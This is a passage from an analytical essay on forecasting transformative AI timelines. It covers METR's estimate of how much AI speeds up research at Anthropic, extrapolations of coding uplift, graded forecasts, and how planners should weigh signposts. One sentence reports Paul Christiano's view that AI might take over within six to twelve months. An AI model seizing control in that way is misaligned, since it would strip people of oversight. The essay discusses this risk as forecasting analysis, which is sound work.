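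It is also unclear what the staff meant by four times. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* offers a strict interpretation, in which the company would be just as happy to lose all AI assistance if its technical staff could instead work four hours for every hour that passed. Everything would have to speed up, including meetings and thinking. The essay considers a fourfold gain in that sense very unlikely. An engineer who finished one program in a quarter of the time could truthfully report a fourfold gain, even if their work as a whole fell far short of the strict standard.

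In informal emoji polls in October, Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. METR treats this as very loose evidence. On Greenblatt's formula, 12 times the labour would make progress about four times as fast, which is twice what METR found, so if METR is right, the staff must be exaggerating. But Cotra notes that 12 is close to the tenfold uplift that should be needed to double progress on the other calculation. Whether the poll supports METR's conclusion therefore depends on which calculation is used.

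METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a newer pilot experiment that avoids the shortage of people willing to work without AI. All participants used AI, but they were randomly assigned different models. Each had eight hours of active work to speed up a fine-tuning script, a program that further trains an existing model. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

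The result covers one task with a clear numerical target, the kind of goal AI handles best. It also compares one model with another, so it does not measure the total benefit of AI. But METR could repeat the experiment with each new model. A shrinking gap between successive models would be one of the few signs of slowing uplift that does not depend on staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds them up.

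### What a slower rise in uplift does to the date

The AI Futures Project's simplest method for dating the Automated Coder extrapolates coding uplift. An uplift of one means that AI gives no help, so the method tracks uplift minus one and assumes that it grows exponentially. It needs three numbers, for which *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gives Kokotajlo's medians:

- Coding uplift was 2 in August 2026.
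- Uplift minus one doubles every five months.
- An Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20.

Uplift minus one has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19) ≈ 4.25 doublings. At five months per doubling, that takes 21 months, so the Automated Coder arrives in May 2028. At ten months per doubling, it arrives in early 2030.

Kokotajlo chose a five-month doubling time as a compromise, partly because Lifland and Greenblatt think growth is slower than Anthropic's surveys suggest. In those surveys, uplift minus one rose from 0.25 to 3 in seven months, doubling about every two months. Part of the rise came from Claude Mythos Preview, which was well above Anthropic's usual trend, and correcting for that gives a doubling time of about three and a half months. If staff always overstate the benefit by the same factor, the surveys still give the right doubling time, so they are more reliable for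 measuring growth than the level of uplift. If October's polls are comparable with the spring survey, they imply a doubling every three to four months.

The starting level matters about as much as the growth rate:

| Coding uplift in August 2026 | Automated Coder if uplift minus one doubles every 5 months | If it doubles every 10 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | May 2029 | Early 2032 |
| 2 | May 2028 | Early 2030 |
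| 4 | September 2027 | Late 2028 |

The required level matters less. In the median case of the project's full model, it is 32, which would delay the milestone by only three and a half months on the faster trend and seven months on the slower one.

A ten-month doubling time would be a serious problem for a plan that depends on 2027. For a plan with a five-year horizon, it would delay the Automated Coder beyond that horizon only if uplift started at about 1.2 or lower, as METR's developer study found. But transformative AI could come considerably later than the Automated Coder, so even if the Automated Coder arrived in early 2030, little time would be left for transformative AI to arrive within the five years.

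### What outsiders cannot see

Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, though METR could say where Anthropic had removed something important. Anthropic said it did this to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Bot Mutiny lists the missing material as key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

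The removals affect some conclusions more than others. Readers can see the capability index and its range of estimates. But Cotra notes that Anthropic removed METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI, so outsiders have to take the 80% figure largely on trust. They also have to take largely on trust the finding, highlighted in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Publishing everything might not settle these questions, because METR says much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

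Public releases can also show an acceleration late or not at all, because a company can use a model for research for months before the public hears of it. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump with Mythos and no lasting change in pace. Adding recent internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9 and made a lasting change more plausible.

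Companies' public statements can also lag behind their private estimates. In a public report in August, Anthropic described a large speed-up from AI that was less than a doubling. A reader could reasonably have assumed a factor of 1.3. Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

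In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold in July. Anthropic later told investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration, which it defines as progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. Cotra thinks the company has already crossed that threshold.

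In this case the public information understated the speed-up. But a company about to sell shares might also have reasons to exaggerate, so METR's independent judgement is useful even without the evidence. However, METR depends on companies for access, and it acknowledges that it could lose some of that access by criticising their redactions. It has also assessed the pace of progress at only one company. If Anthropic refused a second assessment next year, planners would learn very little, since the company might want to conceal a stall as much as a further acceleration.

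### Readings that would undercut short timelines

The case for short timelines would weaken most if researchers kept getting faster while AI progress returned to its old pace. Under Greenblatt's formula, doubling researcher uplift should make progress 46% faster. If uplift doubled but progress slowed, a shortage of chips for experiments or of easy ideas would have to be holding research back, and more capable AI would do little to speed up its own development.

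| Measure | Late 2026 | Reading after a year that favours longer timelines | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pace of improvement, compared with March 2024 to October 2025 | 1.9 times | 1.3 times or less | Saturated tests make progress look slower |
| Doubling time of coding uplift minus one | 5 months in Kokotajlo's estimate | 10 months or more | Staff change what they mean by "faster" |
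| Speed-up from a newer model on METR's fixed task | 1.8 times | Less than 1.2 times between leading models a year apart | The script has little room left for improvement |

If progress stayed at 1.9 times the old rate, that would count against the fastest forecasts, which expect the acceleration to compound. It would give little reason to change a five-year plan, because five years would still bring more than nine years of progress at the old rate. A likelihood ratio of 1.5 seems reasonable for that outcome. A ratio of 5 would be defensible if the pace fell to 1.3 times the old rate or less while uplift kept rising.

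These ratios should be applied to a forecast that already includes November's evidence. Suppose the planner put the probability of short timelines at 60% before METR's assessment and thinks its findings were twice as likely if timelines are short. That raises the probability to 75%. From there, another year at 1.9 would lower it to 67%, while a fall to 1.3 or less would lower it to 38%, which is still too high to redirect new grants and hires in the earlier example.

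If the later assessment shows that the 1.9 was a mistake, for instance because the tests mismeasured Anthropic's older models, the planner should first undo the increase from 60% to 75%, then apply the ratio of 5 to the original 60%. The result is 23%, which is low enough to change the existing plan.

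## How these signposts would have performed in 2025 and 2026

Likelihood ratios for AI signposts are judgements, and the past two years offer a rough check on them. Forecasts of advanced AI moved later during 2025 and much earlier in 2026, so anyone who followed them closely got opposite advice within about a year. The check can't be final because nobody knows yet when transformative AI will arrive, but AI progress up to November 2026 was fast enough to show that some warnings of a slowdown were wrong.

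### Newman's list of indicators

In January 2025, *Are we on the brink of AGI?* (Newman, 2025) described a slow and a fast path to artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can cost-effectively replace people at more than 95% of economic activity. On the slow path, AI in 2035 is at least as much a part of daily life as the smartphone but has not drastically changed the world. Even on the fast path, Newman could hardly imagine AGI before the end of 2028 without several lucky breakthroughs.

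*What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, a version of the essay posted on the forum LessWrong, lists what the public should be able to observe on the fast path. Newman expected major progress on many of the indicators in 2025 and on more or less all of them in 2026. The table splits the first indicator in two because its two parts had different outcomes.

| Indicator of the fast path | End of 2025 | Late 2026 |
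|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models keep improving at mathematics and coding | Yes | Yes |
| The same training works for tasks without clear right answers | No | Partly |
| AI handles work scattered across a company's files, such as planning a marketing campaign | No | Partly |
| AI makes fewer silly mistakes and is harder to trick | Too vague | Too vague |
| Many people use agents that can plan over several hours | Partly | Yes, mainly for programming |
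| People give AI longer and longer tasks and find the results worth the cost | Partly | Yes |
| AI spreads beyond early adopters because it adapts like a new employee | No | Partly |
| A larger model brings a broad leap in ability | No | Yes |
| Spending on data centres keeps growing geometrically | Yes | Yes |
| Each year brings a new technique as important as reasoning models | No | No |

Reasoning is the easiest signpost to score. According to Todd, the best score on FrontierMath reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% in September 2026. But the gains did not carry over to messier work in 2025. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, recalls that people in the industry had hoped they would, yet models that had become much better at mathematics still could not book a flight or organise an event on their own.

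The score for agents depends on when the list is scored. Wiblin recounts that in October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy called agents slop and thought they needed another decade. Two months later, after trying newer ones, Karpathy had never felt so far behind as a programmer. The main cause of this change was Claude Opus 4.5, and anyone scoring the list before its release would have marked agents "no".

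The partial scores for 2026 reflect mixed results, such as those from a Stockholm café that the company Andon Labs put under an AI manager. The AI arranged the electricity and broadband and managed two baristas, but it also ordered 120 eggs that the café could not cook. Within two months, the café's bank balance had fallen from $18,000 to $2,000.

Newman did not say how to measure silly mistakes, and agents have become more reliable at some things but still invent footnotes. "Beyond early adopters" is nearly as vague. AI assisted with 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, which a reader could count as evidence for either path.

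By Newman's rule, the list favoured the slow path at the end of 2025, with two clear successes and five failures. It would still leave some doubt in late 2026. The individual scores were mostly right, but they predicted the following year poorly, largely because of the last row. Newman thought the fast path needed at least one breakthrough a year, probably including one that let models learn continuously from experience. No such breakthrough appeared, and agents became useful anyway. Wiblin's best explanation is that more training made errors at each step rare enough for long tasks to succeed. Models may still need to learn on the job before they can do 95% of economic activity, but the lack of a named technique was weak evidence that progress would slow.

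Newman's list leaves out how much AI speeds up AI research, which the essay calls probably the most important question, because outsiders might not be able to see the answer. METR's assessment of Anthropic later gave outsiders a partial view, and it changed more forecasts in November 2026 than anything on Newman's list did.

### Why people expected a slowdown in late 2025

Wiblin gives several reasons for the gloomy mood besides the failure to carry over to messy work. More than two thirds of the gains from reasoning models seemed to come from letting them think for longer, and companies could not keep increasing thinking time at the same rate without far more chips. Toby Ord estimated that reinforcement learning might use computing power only a millionth as efficiently as earlier training. Models also showed no visible progress at learning from experience.

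The argument about thinking time has held up worst. Redwood Research found that as agents took on longer METR tasks, a successful run still cost about 3% of what a person would cost. Wiblin withdrew much of the argument in July 2026. The worries about messy work and learning were better founded, but neither problem stopped agents from improving at software. Wiblin had already suspected in January that the arguments were missing something, because companies have repeatedly scaled up one method until its returns shrank and then found another.

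In August 2025 Greenblatt used a more precise signpost: a 50% time horizon of eight hours, which very fast progress might have produced by then. GPT-5's was little more than two hours, and Greenblatt concluded that progress was somewhat faster than its historical rate but not much faster. Opus 4.6 passed eight hours in February 2026. The signpost had correctly ruled out the fastest path, but anyone who inferred from it that eight-hour tasks were years away would have been badly wrong.

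The measured trends gave no such warning. The next table applies the thresholds suggested earlier to what outsiders knew around the end of 2025.

| Signpost | Reading that favours longer timelines | Around the end of 2025 | Warning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth of OpenAI's computing power | 2 times or less | About 4 times | No |
| Doubling time of the time horizon | 7 months or more | 3 to 3.6 months for models since 2024 | No |
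| Yearly growth in the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Less than 1.5 times | More than 4 times | No |
| Success at whole jobs | Little improvement in a year | No reading from a year earlier | Unknown |
| Anthropic's pace of improvement | 1.3 times the old pace or less, while uplift rises | No independent estimate | Unknown |

A planner who relied on the first three rows would not have changed strategy. This is only modest evidence for the thresholds, because whoever chose them in late 2026 already knew that progress had not slowed. It does suggest that the false alarm came mainly from arguments about what would happen next rather than from a measured slowdown.

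### The AI Futures Project's forecasts

Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland have published their forecasts often enough for others to follow each change. In the table, "expert-level AI" means AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Expert-level AI | 2028 | 2031 |
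| July–August 2025 | Expert-level AI | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | Expert-level AI | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | Expert-level AI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| January 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |

In November 2026 the group shifted its focus to a harder milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, which Lifland and colleagues all expected to arrive in 2027.

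The figures for 2025 come from the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, which also corrects press reports that exaggerated the change. The *Guardian* and other outlets compared 2027, previously the group's most likely year, with later dates calculated differently. Some presented results based on Lifland's settings as Kokotajlo's view. Kokotajlo's median had moved by between two and three years, but an organisation that relied on the headlines would have thought that the best-known short-timeline forecasters had largely abandoned short timelines.

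Slow progress was only part of the reason timelines lengthened. Lifland's July 2025 revision came partly from correcting the group's own forecasting model, and the November one from a new model's early results. The shortening of timelines in April 2026 was based more on observation. METR's larger task suite showed a faster trend, new AI models stayed on that trend, and Anthropic's coding agent passed $2.5 billion in annualised revenue nine months after its release, as Kokotajlo and colleagues report.

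A change in the question may explain a small part of the later shortening. Since August, the forecasts have assumed that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. Before then, it was unclear whether they allowed for deliberate slowdowns.

The 2025 revisions also look small compared with earlier ones. Kokotajlo's median forecast moved from about 2070 in 2018 to 2027 by the end of 2022. Lifland's moved from 2060 in 2021 to 2031 in April 2025.

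### Grading *AI 2027*

The group also compares events with its 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*. For each quantitative prediction, it estimates how fast events are moving relative to the scenario, so 50% means half as fast. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) put the overall pace at roughly 65% and found most of the qualitative predictions on schedule.

| Prediction | In the scenario | In reality |
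|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a software test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Date of the first $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |

The time horizon's score depends heavily on which forecast it is compared with. The horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central path from the group's 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the group's published curve, which contained an error.

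The overall score also varies with the averaging method. Grouping predictions by category gave 58–66%, while treating each one separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* put the pace at 70–90%, but the group had removed some of the oldest predictions, including those for mid-2025 test scores. The rise from 65% is therefore weak evidence that progress sped up between the two gradings.

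*AI 2027* has AI go from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the same change would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff moved it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. All of these dates fall within five years of the grading, so progress a third slower than the scenario's was no reason to abandon a five-year plan. It mattered much more for plans that assumed 2027 exactly.

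In August, AI's speed-up of AI research was among the items furthest behind schedule, largely because the group had lowered its estimate of the speed-up in early 2025. In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's findings that the speed-up was five months ahead of schedule. A measure that can change that much within three months should not determine a plan unless other measures support it.

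### What a change of course in January 2026 would have cost

Suppose an organisation of 20 people gave short timelines a 60% chance in spring 2025 and was following a short-timeline plan. By January 2026, Kokotajlo's median was at its latest point, and Lifland's was within weeks of its own. Forecasters on the website Metaculus had moved their date for a strong form of AGI from July 2031 to November 2033 over the year. The organisation decides it has been too hasty, so it stops testing current models, starts several staff on doctorates and puts the rest on a ten-year research programme.

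In mid-November the organisation reads the new forecasts and reverses the decision. By then its staff have spent ten and a half months away from the original plan, or 210 person-months. If everyone needs three more months to rebuild their projects and contacts, the loss is 270 person-months, more than half of the 480 the organisation had between January 2026 and the end of 2027.

The slow work would have made up for little of this, because ten months of a doctorate are worth little if the student then leaves. The organisation would have lost far less time if it had redirected only its new hires. Four people joining at even intervals would have spent about 21 person-months on slower projects and 12 changing back, or 33 in total.

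The organisation might not even change back. In the earlier example, it should drop a short-timeline plan when the probability falls below 25% and return to one only above 42%. If it had dropped the plan in January at 25% and then treated METR's findings as twice as likely under short timelines as under longer ones, its estimate would now be 40%, and it should stay on the slower plan unless it had other new evidence. A more cautious organisation whose estimate had fallen only to 43% would now be at 60% and still on its original plan. Overreacting once can therefore keep an organisation on the wrong plan even if it weighs all later evidence correctly.

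Lowering a probability from 60% to 25% takes a likelihood ratio of 4.5. Because computing power, time horizons and revenue were all growing quickly, the evidence at the end of 2025 justified a ratio of perhaps 1.5 to 2. So the decision was a mistake given what people knew then, as well as in hindsight.

### Forecasts and outcomes

In October 2026 Benjamin Todd compared recent forecasts with what had happened.

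| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, August 2025) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, at the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI assistance at the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
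| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of AI researchers surveyed in December 2024) | September 2026 |

The general public underestimated progress most, along with superforecasters, who have excellent records at predicting world events. AI experts did better but were still too slow, and leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that a reader could have done well by expecting what these leaders predicted in six months to happen in six to 18 months. One of their boldest predictions, Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI by early 2027, is still open. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Greenblatt expected events to clearly refute it by mid-2027.

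Todd made two mistakes that a planner could easily repeat. Growth had sped up in 2024, and Todd often forecast a pace halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued. Todd also treated a rise from 2% to 4% on a test as tiny. On the usual growth curve, it is as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%, so progress can be rapid even while scores are low.

Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now. These statistics stayed flat while everything else in the table moved faster than expected, which supports giving flat economic statistics very little weight.

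Forecasters erred in both directions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that they overestimated scores on some tests, expecting 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025, when the best model got 81%. Respondents to the same survey underestimated AI companies' revenue by about half.

Revenue was later misleading in the other direction. In July 2026 Wiblin reported that Anthropic's revenue had been growing at a rate equivalent to 85-fold a year, and that OpenAI and Anthropic were on track for a combined total of over $200 billion by December. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $47 billion in May to about $65 billion at the end of July, which is closer to five- or sevenfold yearly growth. OpenAI's annualised revenue stayed flat in the autumn. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion for the end of the year may also prove too high.

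Ajeya Cotra's forecasts show how hard it is to correct an error by the right amount. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 60% range of 15 to 40 hours. Seven weeks later, after METR's result for Opus 4.6, Cotra judged that forecast much too conservative and guessed over 100 hours. METR's November suite put the best models at around 40 hours. If that was the level in late September and growth continued at the November rate, the longest time horizon would be about 70 hours at the end of the year, which is far above the first forecast but well below the second. A single surprising result may have moved the forecast too far, though the measurements are too uncertain to be sure.

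### Who changed their minds, and who did not

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel was among the most prominent people to argue that AI's weak ability to learn would keep it from doing whole jobs. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have put superintelligence "at least the better part of a decade" away. In November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Patel based this on AI's progress on problems with checkable answers and the evidence from Anthropic.

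Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, still maintains that models' poor learning makes them less productive, and that it is naive to think GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work. But Patel's view of whether AI research can speed up despite this weakness has changed, so signposts about ordinary jobs now matter less to Patel's timeline.

Paul Christiano, a leading AI safety researcher, had reached a similar conclusion by March. Wiblin quotes him as writing that there were no longer "strong quantitative indicators that transformative AI isn't coming soon". *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that by November Christiano thought AI might take over within six to twelve months and called for a pause.

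Ege Erdil's median forecast for full automation is 2040. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. An earlier podcast with Erdil was titled "AGI is still 30 years away", so Erdil's forecast may have moved, though the title may refer to a different milestone.

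High test scores are unlikely to change Erdil's mind. Epoch AI points out that someone can have long timelines without expecting slow progress on tests, if they think tests are a poor measure of progress towards human-level AI. It describes this as a crucial difference between Lifland and Mechanize, the company Erdil co-founded. Erdil's forecasts for 2027 are more useful signposts because they concern other abilities: beating any video game on the Steam store and controlling robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. If AI achieved much more than this in areas other than research, Erdil would have a reason to adopt shorter timelines.

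A 2040 median can also include a substantial chance of short timelines. A 20% chance within about two years implies a higher chance within five, so Erdil's probability could be close to the 25% at which the organisation in the example should change its plan.

Others think the latest swing has gone too far. Tadepalli (*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, 2026) at first largely endorsed METR's findings but then became less comfortable with them. Tadepalli's main objection is that they concern only the automation of AI research. Many people with long timelines accept that this may come soon, but expect AI to stall afterwards for lack of data from other fields. METR's findings at Anthropic don't bear directly on that disagreement.

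### How often the alarms were false

Two years contain very few independent swings in opinion. The pessimism of late 2025 was the only broad warning of longer timelines, and it was wrong about the pace of progress in 2026. One false alarm out of one is compatible with almost any underlying false-alarm rate, and the usual 95% interval runs from 2.5% to 100%.

Whether an alarm about short timelines looks false depends on when it is judged. The excitement about reasoning models in early 2025 looked like a false alarm that December but looks much more reasonable now. In January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought a "country of geniuses" in a data centre was quite likely within two to three years, and even the earliest of those dates has not yet passed. The forecasts for 2027 are also still open, so nobody can yet calculate a false alarm rate for short timelines.

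Individual forecasts provide more cases, and most of the large errors underestimated the pace of progress. These cases are not independent, however, because FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro and the open problem in mathematics all reflect the same improvement in solving problems with checkable answers. Few people made forecasts about hard-to-check work that were precise enough to grade, though a slowdown might matter most there.

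A larger gap in the evidence is that AI progress as a whole did not slow down in these two years. A period of rapid progress can show how often a signpost gives a false warning, but not how often it would detect a real slowdown, and the likelihood ratio depends on both. Suppose one signpost never gives a warning, and another gives one in 80% of years with a slowdown and 10% of years without. After two years without a slowdown, the first will have no false alarms, while the second has a 19% chance of at least one. Such a record tends to favour the first signpost, although it is useless and the second has a likelihood ratio of 8.

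The closest thing to a real slowdown was in the size of training runs. Lifland and Kokotajlo's best guess in February 2026 was that no leading company had done a substantially larger run than GPT-4.5's, and that model had been released a year earlier. Kokotajlo had cited the slowdown in this kind of training as one reason for the longer forecast of February 2025. He was probably right about the slowdown, but reasoning models and better agents more than made up for it. One input can therefore stall without holding back AI as a whole, though it remains unclear what the signposts would show if several stalled together.

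For now, we have to rely on calculation rather than experience. The earlier estimate was that a slowdown in time horizons would take about a year to detect, and the mood of late 2025 reversed in well under a year.

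## Fixing thresholds in advance or judging the evidence as it comes

An organisation could protect itself from swings like the one in late 2025 by writing down in advance which results would change its plan. But AI measurements change so quickly that a rule written one year can be useless the next. Planners can fix some parts of the decision and leave others to judgement, so they need to know how each approach fails.

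### How people reinterpret evidence after seeing it

People who learn how something turned out tend to misremember what they expected, which psychologists call hindsight bias. In a typical experiment, described in *Memory load of information encoded amplifies the magnitude of hindsight bias*, someone guesses how many muscles people use for talking, and might say 30. When researchers later reveal that the answer is 72 and ask for the original guess, people tend to recall a number closer to 72 than the one they gave. The bias appears even when researchers ask people to ignore the answer.

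Training does not reliably stop people from misremembering their earlier judgements as closer to the outcome. In *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading*, 399 people stated their confidence before a task and recalled it afterwards. Their recalled confidence shifted towards their actual results by about a third of a standard deviation, and training in judging their own performance made no significant difference to this shift.

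Trying to ignore what one knows about an outcome helps only partly. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, participants judged how likely an outcome had been, once with hindsight and once as if they did not know what had happened. Two weeks later, they all tried again to judge as if they did not know. Those who had made the hindsight judgment last in the first session gave the true outcome a 63% likelihood, compared with 54% for those who had made it first.

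People can misremember what they expected without feeling that they knew the outcome all along. In *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, participants' recalled expectations moved 7.2 points towards the outcome, yet they rated it as less foreseeable and less inevitable than they had beforehand. The shift in memory is the bigger problem for a planner, because it hides how surprising a result was. After METR reported on Anthropic, Mowshowitz asked people who had suddenly shortened their timelines what they had expected the report to find. Anyone without a written forecast would struggle to answer, but the AI Futures Project could because its August forecasts were on record.

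People also adjust their standards to suit the conclusion they prefer. In *Constructed Criteria*, the psychologists Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen report three studies in which participants assigned men and women to stereotypically male or female jobs. Participants decided that the job required whatever credentials the applicant of the preferred gender had, rather than seeing the men and women as having different strengths. When participants committed to their criteria before learning the applicant's gender, the discrimination disappeared.

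Choosing an applicant is different from forecasting a date, so the effect may be weaker or stronger in AI planning. But people judging AI progress have a similar choice of criteria. If time horizons jump and revenue stalls in the same month, they can give more weight to whichever measure supports the timeline they already favor.

Staff whose jobs depend on a short-timeline plan, and directors who have defended it to donors, have more to lose than those participants did. Dewar and colleagues recognised that politics can lead an organisation to suppress some of its assumptions, and advised planners to review those assumptions occasionally, in private if necessary.

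Judgement can also shift without new evidence. In the comments on the April forecast by Kokotajlo and colleagues, one forecaster said their views fell between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's. After checking the numbers, they found they were close to Lifland on both milestones and admitted that their views were not very stable.

### Evidence has to be able to point both ways

If a result could have shortened someone's timelines, the opposite result should lengthen them. In probability theory, the average of the possible later estimates, weighted by how likely each is, must equal the present estimate. The earlier signpost has a 30% chance of appearing if timelines are long and a 10% chance if they are short. A planner who starts at 60% on short timelines has an 18% chance of seeing it and dropping to 33%, and an 82% chance of not seeing it and rising to 66%. The weighted average is 60%. Planners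 who expect the next result to shorten their timelines, whatever it turns out to be, should shorten them now.

Kokotajlo and colleagues apply this reasoning to the opinions of AI company staff. If nobody at the companies expected an Automated Coder by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt that one would arrive by then. Some researchers there do expect one, so their opinion must count as at least weak evidence in favour.

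One part of the project's 2025 model came close to breaking the rule. It assumed that the time horizon would first double in 4.5 months and that each later doubling would take 10% less time than the last. The sum of these doubling times, 4.5 + 4.05 + 3.65 + …, never exceeds 45 months, so on that curve AI would reach any time horizon within 45 months, whether it started at 15 minutes or 15 nanoseconds. A low reading could delay the forecast slightly, but only a longer doubling time or less confidence in the curve could push it past that limit.

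### What a fixed rule can miss

A threshold tied to METR's old task suite would have been unusable for the best models between May and November 2026, because the suite no longer had tasks that were hard enough. Sarma and colleagues note that leading tests often saturate within two years of release, so a five-year plan may need to replace its tests twice.

A test that remains usable can still give different results depending on the calculation. *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Anthropic's capability index had been rising by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and has risen by about 29 a year since. Under the other assumptions that METR tried, the later figure ranges from roughly 17 to 44 points a year. Someone who had set a threshold of 25 points a year without specifying the method could have declared it either crossed or not crossed.

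Judgement can also allow for mistakes that nobody has found yet. The AI Futures Project's 2025 model gave December 2028 as the median date for a superhuman coder, but Lifland's own median was 2030, partly to allow for unknown errors. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland thinks the later date now looks more accurate. One success does not show that such adjustments usually help, but a rule that automatically followed the model would have prevented this one.

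Some of the best evidence may come from events that nobody chose as signposts in advance. An organisation that considered only signposts chosen in January 2025 would have had to ignore METR's visit to Anthropic.

Sarma and colleagues warn against treating indicators as "trip wires" that set off a response automatically. AI has already passed professional exams and scored near the maximum on tests designed to last for years, and no single one of these events changed policy dramatically. In their view, thresholds are hard to specify, people dispute their significance when AI crosses them, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody can fully foresee. Yet they also recommend concrete triggers for reassessment. These positions are compatible if decision-makers must reconsider the plan when AI crosses a threshold but remain free to decide what to do.

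A duty merely to reconsider is too weak for an organisation with a strong interest in carrying on, because it can hold a review and always find a reason to change nothing. It is better to choose a default action in advance and require the decision-maker to give a written reason for departing from it. Unforeseen evidence can still change the decision, but anyone who wants to ignore the threshold has to justify doing so.

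### Kokotajlo's changed requirement

In April 2026, Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project cut the 80% time horizon required for an Automated Coder from three working years to one, citing "the impressiveness of Opus 4.6". His median date for the milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

The lower requirement probably explains less than half of that change. Kokotajlo also shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 to 4 months in response to METR's newer results. A simple extrapolation from Opus 4.6's 80% time horizon of about 70 minutes separates the effects of the two revisions.

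| Doubling time | Required 80% time horizon | Months to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 months | 3 working years | 68 |
| 4 months | 3 working years | 49 |
| 4 months | 1 working year | 43 |

Here the faster trend removes 19 months and the lower requirement removes six. If the requirement changes first, it removes nine. The project's own model gives earlier dates because it allows growth to speed up. But Lifland's forecast moved by a similar amount, and the update mentions no change in Lifland's requirement.

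A lower requirement can be a reasonable conclusion. If a model with a 70-minute time horizon turns out to be much more useful than expected, agents may need a shorter time horizon than expected to replace engineers. The difficulty is telling such a discovery from a wish to bring the milestone closer. Four questions help:

- Would the same reasoning have moved the target the other way if the result had been disappointing?
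- Can somebody else check the reason?
- Does the forecaster still report the result under the old target?
- Did the forecaster set the new target before the next result arrived?

Kokotajlo does fairly well on the last two. He lists the change separately in the update and gives both numbers, so a reader can undo it, and later models could still miss the new target. The second question is harder for him, because nobody else can measure how impressed he was. He also names no result that would have raised the requirement. If a strong model could cut it to a third, a model that disappointed him by as much should presumably have tripled it to nine years.

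The forecast also used Opus 4.6 first as evidence of a faster trend and then as the reason for a lower requirement. The growth rate of time horizons and the usefulness of a given time horizon are separate questions, so this isn't necessarily double counting. But a general feeling that the model was impressive could easily influence both answers.

A firmer version would have specified beforehand how much faster engineers should work with a model that had a 70-minute time horizon. The requirement could then be lowered if the speed-up was larger than that or raised if it was smaller. The project moved in this direction in August, when it began to favour coding uplift. But changing the measure creates another opportunity to choose convenient numbers. The forecasters tried not to look at the results while choosing their inputs, but Lifland saw the output of the simple uplift model before setting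 the uplift inputs.

The same update treats an unwelcome result more carefully. *AI 2027* had predicted that the public would pay much more attention to AI, but the survey chosen to measure this showed no progress. The forecasters wonder whether they should have picked a better measure, but they still report the miss as their biggest predictive error. They also kept the original score, so readers can judge for themselves whether the measure was at fault.

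### Sceptics who raise the bar

The objection in *Five Hinge‑Questions* that no language model had produced a new theorem is now out of date. A sceptic might reply that mathematics is a special case because computers can check the answers, so success there is little evidence of what models can do in other work.

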